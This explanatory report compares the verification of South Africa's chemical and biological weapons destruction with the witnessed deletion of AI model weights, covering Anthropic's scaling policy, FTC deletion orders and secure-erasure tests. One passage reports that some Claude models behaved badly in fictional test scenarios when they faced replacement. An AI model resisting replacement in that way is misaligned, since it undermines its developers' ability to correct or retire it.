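The tests identified only the contents of the samples, so they could not confirm what was dumped at sea. If half of the 112 drums and other containers on the certificate had been filled with sand, an inspector who opened five at random before loading would have missed the fraud only about 3 per cent of the time. But anyone who chose which samples to test could have made sure that all of them were genuine.

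In 1997 the Attorney-General asked the air force about the flight. The head of the air force replied that it had no flight plan or passenger list, that it did not know who the four or five people aboard were, and that the plane had allegedly carried 20 blue drums. De Bruyn mentioned 18 blue plastic drums, which Basson had told him contained methaqualone. His count matches the 18 plastic drums of methaqualone on the certificate, but the certificate also lists 94 other containers, most of them metal. Both men may have mentioned only the blue drums because they stood out, or most of the listed load may never have been on the plane.

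The quantities are also hard to reconcile. Most of the figures below come from project papers and testimony that Gould and Folb collected.

| Substance | Made, bought or in store | Dumped, according to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Methaqualone | 1,000 kg that Delta G began making in 1988; 500 kg bought in Croatia in 1992 | 1,000 kg |
| MDMA | 50 to 70 kg, then 912 kg, both made in 1992 | 912.5 kg |
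| Cocaine | 30 kg in store in November 1992 | 37 kg |
| BZ | 1,000 kg in store in November 1992 | 980 kg |
| CR, a strong tear gas | 20 tons made by 1989, half of it put into munitions | None listed |

The military had only 500 kilograms of methaqualone in store in November 1992. Basson was then buying another 500 from Croatia, although the military was already preparing to get rid of such drugs. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported that this purchase reached South Africa, and said that neither Knobel nor Basson had adequately explained it. If the drug did arrive, the store and the purchase add up to the 1,000 kilograms on the certificate, but about half of Delta G's own production is missing. The committee later sent Basson back to Croatia to recover money lost in the deal, so the drug may not have arrived. In that case, there was too little methaqualone to fill the drums.

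The certificate accounts for Delta G's larger batch of MDMA almost exactly, but not for the smaller one. Some time after March 1993, a pharmacist filled a million capsules with a powder that police later identified as MDMA. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of selling the drug, and prosecutors charged him with possessing 3,158 capsules. He denied selling it, and in 2002 a court acquitted him of every charge. Gould and Folb take the capsules as a sign that the MDMA was not destroyed. But the smaller batch could have filled a million capsules with 50 to 70 milligrams each, so the capsules are better evidence that the certificate did not cover everything than that the dumping was invented.

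At the January meeting with Louw, officials decided not to reveal their work on CR in South Africa's declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The country's account would therefore have been incomplete even with a perfect record of the flight.

The convention also forbids destroying chemical weapons by dumping them in water, although it did not take effect until 1997. Dumping also made later checks much harder, because drums dropped from a plane are far harder to find than the missile engines that UNSCOM could dig up five years after Iraq buried them.

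### Thirteen disks and four trunks

Project Coast's managers wanted to destroy the paper records but keep the technical knowledge. At the end of 1989, Basson and Knobel asked a government auditor for permission to destroy project documents. They argued that the papers took up too much space to guard properly, that some were out of date, and that nothing would be lost because the front companies had most of the technical papers. But the companies already had orders to destroy anything that could link them to the military. The auditor approved the request in 1990.

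In 1993 the committee decided to put all the technical data on optical disks and destroy the originals. The work went to a company owned by Philip Mijburgh, Delta G's former managing director. He later testified that his staff had copied Delta G's research reports, but he could not say whether they had copied Roodeplaat's or what had happened to the disks.

Knobel said that he received 13 disks. After the United States and Britain expressed concern about them in 1994, officials locked them in a small safe inside a larger one. Nobody could open both safes unless the president, Knobel and Colonel Ben Steyn, who had succeeded Basson, were all present. This protected the 13 disks, but it could not rule out that someone had made another.

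In January 1995 the committee told Knobel to find out whether the paper records were gone. He asked Basson, who assured him that they were. Two years later, after Basson's arrest, investigators found four trunks of project documents, including technical papers from both front companies, at the home of one of his associates. Basson told the court that he had believed these papers were destroyed, and the judge accepted this. Other copies may also have survived, because scientists from Roodeplaat told Gould and Folb that they had kept reports they were supposed to hand in.

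The trunks gave investigators much of their evidence about the programme. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission criticised Knobel for agreeing to destroy documents and said he should have kept them under restricted access. The IAEA's inspectors, by contrast, had read the nuclear papers before they helped burn them.

The fate of Roodeplaat's bacteria is even less well documented than that of the chemicals. Gould and Folb know of no document showing that anyone destroyed them. Mike Odendaal, the former head of microbiology, said that when he left he gave the culture collection to André Immelman, the head of research, and believed that Immelman would destroy it. Some other scientists thought that colleagues might have taken cultures for their own research. Even a count of the vials would have proved little, because a few living cells are enough to grow a new stock.

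### What investigators could establish

In a secret briefing in 1996, officials told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the programme had been defensive and that South Africa had dismantled it. Because of the trunks, the commission decided there was more to learn and started a full investigation in February 1998, with four months left for investigative work. Basson testified on 31 July, just before the commission's power to hold such hearings ran out. He gave evidence for almost twelve hours, but legal arguments took up much of the time. The commission concluded that the documents cast doubt on whether anyone had destroyed the substances on 27 January 1993, and it could not say where the substances had gone.

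The judge in Basson's trial, Willie Hartzenberg, reached the opposite conclusion from much of the same material. He saw no reason to doubt Basson's account that the substances had been destroyed. Prosecutors had accused Hartzenberg of bias in 2000 and asked him to step down, but he refused. The disagreement could have arisen without bias, though, because the prosecution in a criminal trial must prove its case. An acquittal therefore does not verify the dumping, since missing records usually help the accused, whereas they had counted against Iraq.

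Later research covers the programme's history better than the fate of its stocks. Gould (2005), in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981*, drew on more than 50 interviews. She had been an investigator for the commission and Folb its scientific adviser, so their study is not fully independent of its findings. Gould writes that the scientists' recollections were influenced by how they wanted to appear, and that the committee's minutes included only what its members wanted on record. She suspects that officials kept their reports vague so that both writer and reader could deny things later. The public collection of technical reports is also incomplete. The South African History Archive's *TRC 11* catalogue entry lists papers on Project Coast among 34 "sensitive" boxes of contested commission material.

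Foreign governments looked at the programme but not at the destruction. In April 1994, more than a year after the claimed dumping, the American and British ambassadors asked President de Klerk to confirm that the programme had ended and that no biological weapons remained. According to Knobel, the project officer briefed experts from the two countries over three days, and the experts visited Roodeplaat, which was by then in liquidation.

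The two governments also wanted an honest declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention, which South Africa had ratified in 1975. South Africa instead declared a defensive programme that had run from 1987 to 1992, and did not mention Roodeplaat or the work on killing people. It maintained this account until at least 2000, after the commission's public hearings had contradicted it. The visiting experts therefore had no truthful declaration to compare with what they saw.

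American and British officials also worried about what Basson himself knew, because he had been travelling to Libya. They urged South Africa to rehire him so that the military could control him, and it did in 1995.

### How far the comparison goes

The certificate for the sea dumping is dated six days after de Klerk told Parliament about the nuclear bombs. In both programmes the government chose its own witness to the destruction. De Bruyn watched over drums whose contents he apparently knew only from Basson, and nothing was left to measure afterwards. Wynand Mouton, the nuclear programme's auditor, checked the return of uranium. His check was stronger evidence than de Bruyn's, largely because IAEA inspectors could later measure the uranium themselves.

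Inspection clearly helped in the nuclear case, because the IAEA could address the suspicion that the government had hidden uranium. Nobody could do the same for the methaqualone. But the programmes also differed in other ways, so inspection alone cannot explain why the nuclear case went better.

Bacteria are harder to trace than uranium. Street drugs are easy to sell, so an individual had more reason to steal them. Two state bodies had kept records of the bomb uranium, but one man controlled most of the information in Project Coast, the chemical and biological programme.

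The government also had more to lose by being open about Project Coast. Unlike the nuclear bombs, the biological work violated a treaty that South Africa had joined, and full disclosure could have exposed murders. The government also had no obvious body to invite, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and the chemical convention was four years from taking effect. Governments are more likely to invite inspectors when their records are good and their secrets are less damaging, which makes inspection look more effective than it is.

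Inspectors who arrived in mid-1993 might not have learned much more than the commission did in 1998. Witnesses' memories would have been fresher, but the drums would already have been in the sea. The safeguards Louw had ordered would probably have helped more, and they did not require foreign inspectors. A police chemist could have weighed the drums, opened some at random and kept the samples.

Despite the missing evidence, South Africa has not remained under suspicion. According to NTI's *South Africa Chemical Overview*, the country is not currently thought to have a chemical weapons programme. That confidence probably owes more to the change of government in 1994 than to the record of the dumping, which can't support it. The new leaders had little reason to keep weapons that their predecessors had developed to use against them. But the new government's good faith was not evidence of whether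 individuals had kept drugs, bacteria or copies of the files.

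## Deletion promised and claimed by technology companies

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised to delete a model's weights if it could not protect them from thieves. The policy is the company's set of voluntary rules for models that might help to cause a catastrophe. The promise did not mention a witness to the deletion or a record of it, whereas South Africa's defence minister asked for a police witness and samples when he ordered the military to destroy its stocks of incapacitating agents. Anthropic dropped the promise from the next version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026.

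### A promise to delete

Under version 2.2, Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of this threshold, it had to protect the model's weights under what it called the ASL-3 Security Standard, which was meant to stop most attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies, from stealing them.

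If Anthropic could not meet that standard straight away, it could use an interim measure that gave the same protection, such as moving the weights to an isolated network with no other purpose. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It added that this should rarely be necessary.

On its website, Anthropic (2026) summarises the changes it made in each version and lists no change to this promise in version 2.1 or 2.2, so the promise probably dates back at least to version 2.0, of October 2024. In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) had already warned that merely possessing a powerful model could be dangerous. It set out the security it would need to store such a model's weights, and promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew that security.

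The 2025 promise had no deadline, and Anthropic did not define which files counted as the model's weights. A company could delete the finished model and still have a version saved a week earlier in training that was almost as capable.

Anthropic also treated deletion less formally than the steps before it. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, had to share any plan for an interim measure with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The sentence about deletion contained no similar requirement. The officer would presumably have overseen a deletion as part of the job but, as an employee, would not have been an independent witness.

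Another problem is that Anthropic would have deleted a model under this rule only after failing to secure it, when a thief is most likely to have a copy already. Iraq and South Africa had physical control of their weapons when they destroyed them, so nobody had to ask whether a thief had copied the weapons. A developer could honestly delete every file it held, and the model could still be in use elsewhere.

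Employees could keep copies too. In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer had to protect against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. The company argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model, and that the main weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. That ranking of risks is reasonable for a model in everyday use, but those same employees would be the ones able to carry out a deletion and best placed to keep a copy. Project Coast had a similar weakness because it depended on Wouter Basson.

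Even after a complete deletion, the developer could train a similar model, because it would still have the training data, software, chips and staff. Anthropic addressed this by promising not to train another model of comparable or greater ability until it met the security standard. It would monitor each new model's abilities during training and pause if they reached the deleted model's level. An outsider would therefore have had to check both the deletion and the promise not to train a replacement. Deletion happens once, at a known time, but the promise has to hold for months or years, and a developer could break it in any data centre it uses.

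The IAEA wanted every leftover bomb part in South Africa to be harder to restore than to make again. A deleted model meets that test easily, since training it again is the only way to get it back. But the developer has already trained the model and knows which methods worked, so the test is less reassuring than it was for bomb parts.

### The promise disappears

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and which the company describes as a comprehensive rewrite, contains no promise to delete weights. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic expects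 to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

This argument fits a pause in training better than it fits deletion. A company that pauses may lose ground to a less careful rival, but keeping a dangerous model it can't protect creates a risk of theft however its rivals behave. The argument would still apply to deletion if the rivals' models were just as dangerous and easy to steal, because one company's deletion would then change little.

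Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, does not restore the promise in its main text. Anthropic can still choose to delete a model, and it says its commitments do not prevent it from taking other precautions, such as declining to train or release a model. But it no longer says there is a point at which it would have to give a model up.

Losing the rule probably matters little in practice. A company that can run a large data centre can nearly always put a file on an isolated machine, so the condition for deletion would seldom have arisen. Keeping the weights under guard also lets researchers study what made the model dangerous. But with a firm rule, employees, journalists or regulators could have asked Anthropic whether it had met its security standard and, if not, whether it had deleted the weights.

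The newer policy does provide more outside scrutiny in general. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must bring in an outside reviewer if a report both covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in the company, sees a nearly complete version of the report and publishes an assessment.

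Somebody in that position might be a credible witness to a deletion, but the reports do not have to cover the models that Anthropic would be most likely to delete. They cover models it has released, and models it uses internally that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic trained a model, found in testing that it could design a new virus, and deleted it without using it, the reports would not have to mention it. Outsiders might never learn that the model had existed, so they would have nothing to check a claim of deletion against.

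Anthropic's plans for its own records may be more useful. For models that could automate research, it intends to collect and keep logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees. If the logs recorded every copy made of a model's weights, inspectors could use them to account for those copies, as they used the enrichment plant's operating records to account for South Africa's uranium. But a laboratory can't date an electronic log as it can ink or paper, so the log would need some other protection against later changes, and Anthropic would be keeping it itself.

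In non-binding security plans from October 2024, still on its website, Anthropic said that employees should get only temporary access to model weights, with a stated reason and another employee's approval. It also planned to monitor who used the weights. These measures are meant to prevent theft, but they would also leave fewer people and machines to check after a deletion. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders, which would make the check harder because anyone counting copies of a model later would have to tell the decoys from the real files.

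### Deleted, retired or withheld

While the promise to delete was still in force, Anthropic also promised to preserve models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, committed it to keeping the weights of every model it had released, and of any model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping model weights. Some users value particular older models, and researchers can still learn from them. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic thought keeping the weights might make such behaviour less likely. More speculatively, it said models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It also wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

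For almost four months, Anthropic was committed both to deleting the weights of any model it could not secure and to preserving the weights of every model it had released. If it had released a model and later found that it could not protect the weights, the two promises would have conflicted. The November announcement included no exception for this case. Anthropic could have avoided the conflict by keeping the weights on an isolated network, which would have satisfied both promises. The potential for conflict ended in February, when Anthropic dropped the promise to delete.

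Anthropic's promise to preserve models does not cover those it never releases and hardly uses, so it could delete one of these without breaking the promise. But outsiders know least about such models, since no customer has used them and there may be no published test results.

On 5 January 2026 Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, this was its first model to go through a full retirement process under the new commitments. A model's file usually still exists after a company retires, withdraws or shelves the model, though the news can easily sound as if the model is gone.

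| What the developer does | What happens to the weights | What outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|
| Decides not to release a model | The developer keeps them | Nothing, unless the developer announces it |
| Withdraws a model from use | The developer keeps them and can restore the service | Users lose access |
| Retires a model and preserves it | The developer stores them for the long term | Users lose access |
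| Deletes a model | They are gone, if the developer found every copy | Users lose access, if they ever had it |

Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* drew the same distinction between withdrawing a model and deleting it. If Anthropic could not prevent people from misusing a model, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one, and could bring the original back once the safeguards were ready. Anthropic would delete weights only if it could not protect them from theft. Users lose access in either case, so losing access is almost no evidence that the weights were deleted.

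Preservation is far easier to demonstrate than deletion. If somebody doubts that Anthropic still has Claude Opus 3, the company can run the model and compare its answers with those users saved while it was in service. The company would have no similar way to show that it had deleted the model.

### Deletion on a regulator's orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also ordered companies to delete models. It began doing so in 2019, according to *The Deletion Remedy* by the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025). The first such order came out of its investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook users' data.

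Until then, a company that had misused data could usually expect to pay a fine, delete the data and agree to change its practices. But deleting the data used to train a model does not delete the model. A company could truthfully tell the regulator that it had deleted a million people's records, without mentioning that it still had what it most wanted to keep, a program that predicted those people's behaviour.

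The FTC's order of November 2019 therefore required the deletion of both the data and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came wholly or partly from it. Wilf-Townsend writes that every later order of this kind has used similar language. In January 2021 the FTC applied the remedy to Everalbum, a photo-storage company. Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the order required the company to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In February 2024 the FTC announced an order against Avast, a security software company that it accused of selling customers' browsing data after claiming its products would block online tracking. Avast also had to pay $16.5 million.

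The FTC's wording covers much more than Anthropic's promise to delete "model weights". Developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation), and the small model may pick up some of the large one's abilities. A company that deleted only the large model's weights could say it had kept its promise. Under the FTC's wording, the company would also have to delete the small model if it had trained the large one on the wrongly obtained data. A developer that wanted people to believe a dangerous ability was gone would need a similarly broad definition of what it must delete.

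However, a broad definition is harder to check. An inspector would need to know which data went into each of the company's models and which models helped train others, and usually only the company has that information. If it kept poor records, even its own engineers might not know which models the order covered. South Africa had the same difficulty with its unrecorded natural and depleted uranium.

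Wilf-Townsend objects instead that the rule can be grossly disproportionate. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because a company must destroy a model if any fraction of the training data was unlawful. This applies even if that data added nothing to the model's value and the company didn't know about the problem. He thinks the remedy was plausibly reasonable in the FTC's cases so far, but he worries about much larger models and about private lawsuits, in which a single loss could destroy a company's most valuable asset. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute specifically provided for it. He wants courts to weigh the company's culpability, the harm to each side and the available alternatives before ordering deletion.

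His argument is about fairness, but it also affects whether anyone should believe a company that says it has complied. The more valuable the model, the more a company gains by secretly keeping a copy. Suppose that a model is worth $50 million to its owner, and that the owner sees a 5 per cent chance of being caught with a copy. If the owner gets caught, it loses the model and pays a fine of *F* million dollars. Keeping a copy then pays, on average, whenever

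*0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × F > 0*

which means whenever the fine is less than $950 million. If the chance of being caught rises to 50 per cent, a fine of $50 million is enough to remove the profit. These figures are invented, and they leave out the risk of prison and the honesty of the people involved. They do show why a heavier penalty cannot easily make up for weak checking. They also suggest that a milder remedy, of the kind Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider, might bring more honest compliance.

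When a developer chooses to delete a dangerous model, rather than being made to as a punishment, its claim is somewhat easier to believe, just as South Africa's own reasons for giving up the bomb helped its case. But the model would still be worth a great deal of money, unlike South Africa's bombs once the government wanted trade and recognition more than a deterrent. An employee might also disagree with the decision and keep a copy, as some of Roodeplaat's scientists kept reports they were supposed to hand in.

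### How much outsiders can see

To judge whether a developer has deleted a model, outsiders need some idea of where it kept the weights and who could copy them. Companies publish very little about this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. On the promise to protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models, 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent, compared with 53 per cent across all eight promises.

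The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, three of which concerned weights. For these three, they looked for evidence that a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to employees who needed it. The 16 companies averaged 17 per cent, which is eight yes answers out of 48 if each question counted equally. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

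A company could have excellent security and still score zero, because Wang and colleagues counted only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and they have a good reason to keep some details from thieves. The researchers also point out that the promise is poorly suited to companies that largely do not develop models, so some of the zeros mean less than others. They acknowledge that they may have missed some evidence, because companies sometimes put documents deep in their websites or take them down.

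The scores are better evidence of what the public can know than of what the companies do. Someone deciding whether to believe a deletion claim from one of the 11 companies would have had no published account of who could reach the weights before the deletion. Even a perfect score would not have shown how many copies of a model existed, whether the company recorded each copy, or how it disposed of old ones, because none of the three questions covered these points.

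The need to keep security details secret also does not fully explain companies' silence. A company can say that an outside auditor has counted the copies of a model without revealing where they are. In South Africa, the IAEA similarly published its conclusion about the bombs but kept their designs secret. Wang and colleagues think most companies could reveal more without harming their security or business.

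They blame part of the problem on how the White House obtained the promises, with no means of monitoring whether companies kept them. They recommend that any future commitment state its exact goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. They also suggest that companies could report on what they had done six months after making a promise. Anthropic's promise to delete weights had a clear enough goal but did not say what evidence would show that the company had deleted them. Tariq Aziz and Richard Butler had argued over the same omission in 1998.

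## How deletion of model weights could be recorded, witnessed and tested

Before deleting a dangerous model, a developer could agree with an outside witness on what evidence would be enough to show that it was deleted. Iraq and UNSCOM never managed to agree on such evidence. The developer could take much of the procedure from the weapons cases, but some of the checks that worked on missiles and uranium would not work on model weights.

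Anyone with access to a model can copy it perfectly. Erasing a file leaves no debris, so inspectors cannot return five years later and read a serial number off the remains, as UNSCOM did. A developer that still has its training data, code and methods can also rebuild the model.

Weights are easier to check than weapons in one respect. A witness can test a storage device and show that it holds only data the witness chose, whereas UNSCOM could never establish so completely what a stretch of desert held. But the result applies only to that device, and no test can rule out a copy on one the witness has never seen.

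### Proving that one device is empty

The test comes from *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010). Perito and Tsudik wanted to clear malicious software from small, cheap devices such as the wireless sensors used in power and water networks. Earlier tests had the device compute a checksum, a short number that depends on what is in its memory. An infected device could sometimes still produce the right checksum, for example by compressing the genuine program to make room for the malicious one. Perito and Tsudik proposed filling the memory completely, so that nothing else would fit. They called this a proof of secure erasure.

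Suppose that the memory holds *n* bits, each of them a 0 or a 1.

1. The tester generates *n* random bits and sends them to the device.
2. The device writes them over everything in its memory.
3. The device reads the *n* bits back out and returns them.
4. The tester compares them with the originals.

A device that secretly kept *b* bits of old data would have room for only *n − b* of the random bits. It could not compress them, because random data has no pattern to exploit. It would have to guess the missing bits, with a 1 in 2^*b* chance of getting them all right. If it had kept just 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, the chance would be less than 1 in 10^30.

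Returning all the data doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device returns only a checksum of the random data. They used a keyed checksum, which can't be started without the key, and made the last bits of the data the key, so the device must store everything that arrives before them. With an ordinary checksum, the device could do the calculation as the data arrived and never store any of it.

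In a test of the method on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, the random data took about 59 seconds to arrive, and the fastest of the three checksums timed took another 28 seconds.

The test works only if the tester knows exactly how much memory the device has and nobody has altered the hardware. The program that runs the test must be in read-only memory, where an attacker can't change it. The device must also have no outside help, or it could send the random data to another machine and fetch it back when asked.

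Those conditions are reasonable when the owner of a sensor is looking for a hacker's software, or when a device changes hands and the new owner wants proof that it is clean. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the second use. But with a deleted model, the owner of the machines is under suspicion. A developer can open a server, add a drive and close it again. Perito and Tsudik remark that no software test can succeed against altered hardware, so a witness would also have to open the machines, count the drives and unplug the network cables.

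### From a sensor to a data centre

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send that much random data at 10 gigabits a second is

*16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 1,600 seconds*

or about 27 minutes. But the witness has to fill all the storage where a copy might be, which could be thousands of times larger than the model.

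| Storage to fill | Connection | Time to send the random data |
|---|---|---|
| 644 kilobytes (the sensor) | 11,000 bytes a second | 59 seconds |
| 2 terabytes | 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 10 petabytes | 100 gigabits a second | 9 days |
| 10 petabytes | Ten lines of 100 gigabits a second | 22 hours |

The last three rows assume that the lines run at full speed and the drives can keep up. The sensor's radio reached only about a third of its advertised rate. At a third of the speed, nine days would become about four weeks.

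Checking the data can be much quicker than sending it. Perito and Tsudik suggested asking for a checksum of randomly chosen blocks instead of the whole memory. If the device failed to store a fraction *f* of the blocks, a sample of *t* blocks would expose it with probability

*1 − (1 − f)^t*

To hide a 2-terabyte model in 10 petabytes of storage, a developer would have to leave out only 0.02 per cent of the random data. A sample of 512 blocks, the number in Perito and Tsudik's example, would catch this about 10 per cent of the time. A sample of 23,000 would catch it 99 per cent of the time, and with blocks of one megabyte each, that is only 23 gigabytes to check. (In their example 1 per cent of the blocks are missing, and they put the chance of detection at 99.94 per cent. Their formula gives 99.4.)

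If the witness tested one machine at a time, a dishonest developer could move the model to a machine that had already passed. To prevent this, the witness could leave the random data in place and ask for the checksums only when every machine was full. Each machine would need different random data, because otherwise one machine could supply the checksums for the rest.

Other files are a harder problem, because a developer's storage also contains other models, customers' records and software that it needs to keep. The developer would have to move these out before the test, and could hide an encrypted copy of the model among them under another name. The test is therefore most practical for a model that has only ever been kept on a small, isolated group of machines. A developer that expects to train a dangerous model could plan for this from the start.

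### Destroying keys and destroying drives

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its current guidance on wiping storage, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), in September 2025. In the July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) explain why overwriting a drive may not be enough. Their example is a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach only 900. The drive uses the rest to improve its performance and lifespan, and old data can remain there. Drives like this with ten petabytes of usable space would have about 1.4 petabytes of spare room, enough for nearly 700 copies of a 2-terabyte model. A developer would probably need to alter the drives' internal software to hide a copy there, but an honest developer could leave fragments there by accident.

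If a developer has always stored the model in encrypted form, it can destroy the encryption key instead. The encrypted file remains, but nobody can read it. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, and that it may be the only workable method for cloud storage, where the customer has no access to the physical drives. It also makes forgotten backups unreadable if they were encrypted with the same key, which matters a great deal for an honest developer with untidy records.

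The method fails if anyone stored the model before turning encryption on, or if a copy of the key survives. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on it when an organisation has backed up its keys or given them to someone else to hold, unless the organisation is very confident about how those keys were handled. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, so an employee could write it on paper. The chips that run a model also need its decrypted weights, so anyone with access to those machines has a chance to save an unencrypted copy.

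Physical destruction comes closest to what inspectors did with missiles. A witness can record each drive's serial number, watch workers melt or burn the drive, and check the remains. The manufacturer's delivery records could help establish how many drives the developer bought, much as the Soviet supplier's records did for Iraq's Scuds. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverising drives unless they held only the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much data in a small area. They also say that shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable.

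| Method | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filling storage with random data | The witness can test the result | Spare capacity and altered hardware |
| Destroying the key | It takes less than a second and reaches forgotten encrypted copies | Other copies of the key and unencrypted copies of the model |
| Destroying the drives | The witness can see it and match serial numbers | Copies on any other drive |

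A developer could use all three methods on the same drives, starting with erasing the key. A few terabytes of storage cost very little compared with training a large model, so expense is a poor reason not to melt the drives.

The draft also includes a template certificate to fill in for each wiped device, with its serial number, the method and tool used, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that such records show only that particular devices were wiped. In the IAEA's terms, they are evidence of correctness but not of completeness, because they cannot show that the organisation wiped everything unless it has tracked all its storage devices since they arrived.

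### The rules for chemical weapons

Governments have already agreed on how inspectors should watch an owner destroy chemical weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published the rules, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, as *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*.

A state must declare how much of each chemical it has, give the coordinates and a map of every store, and list its munitions by type and number. By the time it submits this declaration, it must have stopped moving weapons out of the stores, except to destroy them. Inspectors then promptly count the weapons and check their contents before anyone destroys them. During this work, the inspectors attach seals that would show whether anyone had removed something. The Security Council had set the same sequence of declaration, inspection and destruction for Iraq.

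The state must send in a detailed plan at least 60 days before each year's destruction begins, and within 60 days after the year ends it must report how much it destroyed. It can choose its own method, but it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. It must also use a facility where inspectors can verify the process.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, has applied these rules to the stockpiles of every country that declared one. On 7 July 2023 it announced that it had verified the destruction of the last declared weapon, at a plant in Kentucky (OPCW, 2023). But AFP (2023) reported that President Joe Biden was still urging Russia and Syria to admit to undeclared programmes. Even after 26 years of work, and with the legal right to inspect, the organisation could confirm the destruction only of weapons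 that states had declared.

### Before anything is erased

A developer that followed the convention's order would first identify the model. It could compute a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file that matches a modern hash. Since the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, the developer could publish it or give it to an outsider as soon as training ended.

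The hash would serve some of the same purpose as engine numbers did in Iraq, because it would tie the erased file to the one on the list. It would be much less useful for finding hidden copies, because someone could change one weight in a stolen copy and the model would work just as well but have a different hash.

A hash also doesn't show that the file is the dangerous model. A developer could hash and delete a weaker model, or a file of random numbers, and keep the real one. Iraq did something similar when it scattered parts of conventional warheads where it claimed to have destroyed special ones. The witness would therefore need to see the file running and compare its answers with results from earlier tests.

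In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the similar problem of how one country could be sure it was testing another country's real model. They suggest using a protected part of the chip that runs only software both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets to the other. They caution that current AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

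The developer would then list every copy, including versions saved during training, backups, copies held by cloud providers or outside testers, and smaller models trained on the large one's answers. For each copy, the list should give the machine's serial number, the date it was made, and the names of everyone who could access it. The list should also include copies the developer had already erased. The chemical convention similarly requires states to declare large past transfers going back to 1946.

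The witness should check this list against somebody else's records. A cloud company's storage bills and access logs could serve, if the company does not own a stake in the developer. There may be no outside record for machines that the developer owns. The developer could at least make its own logs harder to rewrite unnoticed by sending an outsider a hash of each day's log. If anyone later altered an entry, the hashes would no longer match. The hashes would not reveal a copy of the weights that an employee kept out of the log on the day the copy was made.

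As soon as it hands over the list, the developer should block further copying and disconnect the machines, and the witness should seal them before anyone erases anything. UNSCOM could immediately account for the missiles it watched Iraq destroy, but it needed more than six years to account for those Iraq destroyed on its own.

In an emergency, a developer may have no time to find a witness before deleting a model. If thieves are in its network, for example, disconnecting the machines and cutting their power would usually stop the theft as quickly as deletion would, and would leave the evidence for a witness to examine the next day. If the developer could not isolate the machines, it could destroy the encryption key and keep the encrypted files. A witness could later match those files to hashes deposited before the emergency, but could not confirm that every copy of the key was gone.

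The developer could prepare for this by splitting the decryption key in advance and giving one part to the witness, so that nobody could decrypt the stored weights without both parts. The witness could then destroy its part on request, from anywhere. Like the double safe that held Project Coast's disks, the split key would protect only what was locked behind it and could not rule out a copy made earlier.

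### Erasing, testing and interviewing

During the erasure, the witness should generate the random data, choose the blocks to check and run the comparison on equipment that the developer has not handled. If the developer chose which drives to test, the test would be as weak as the police tests on the samples that Wouter Basson supplied.

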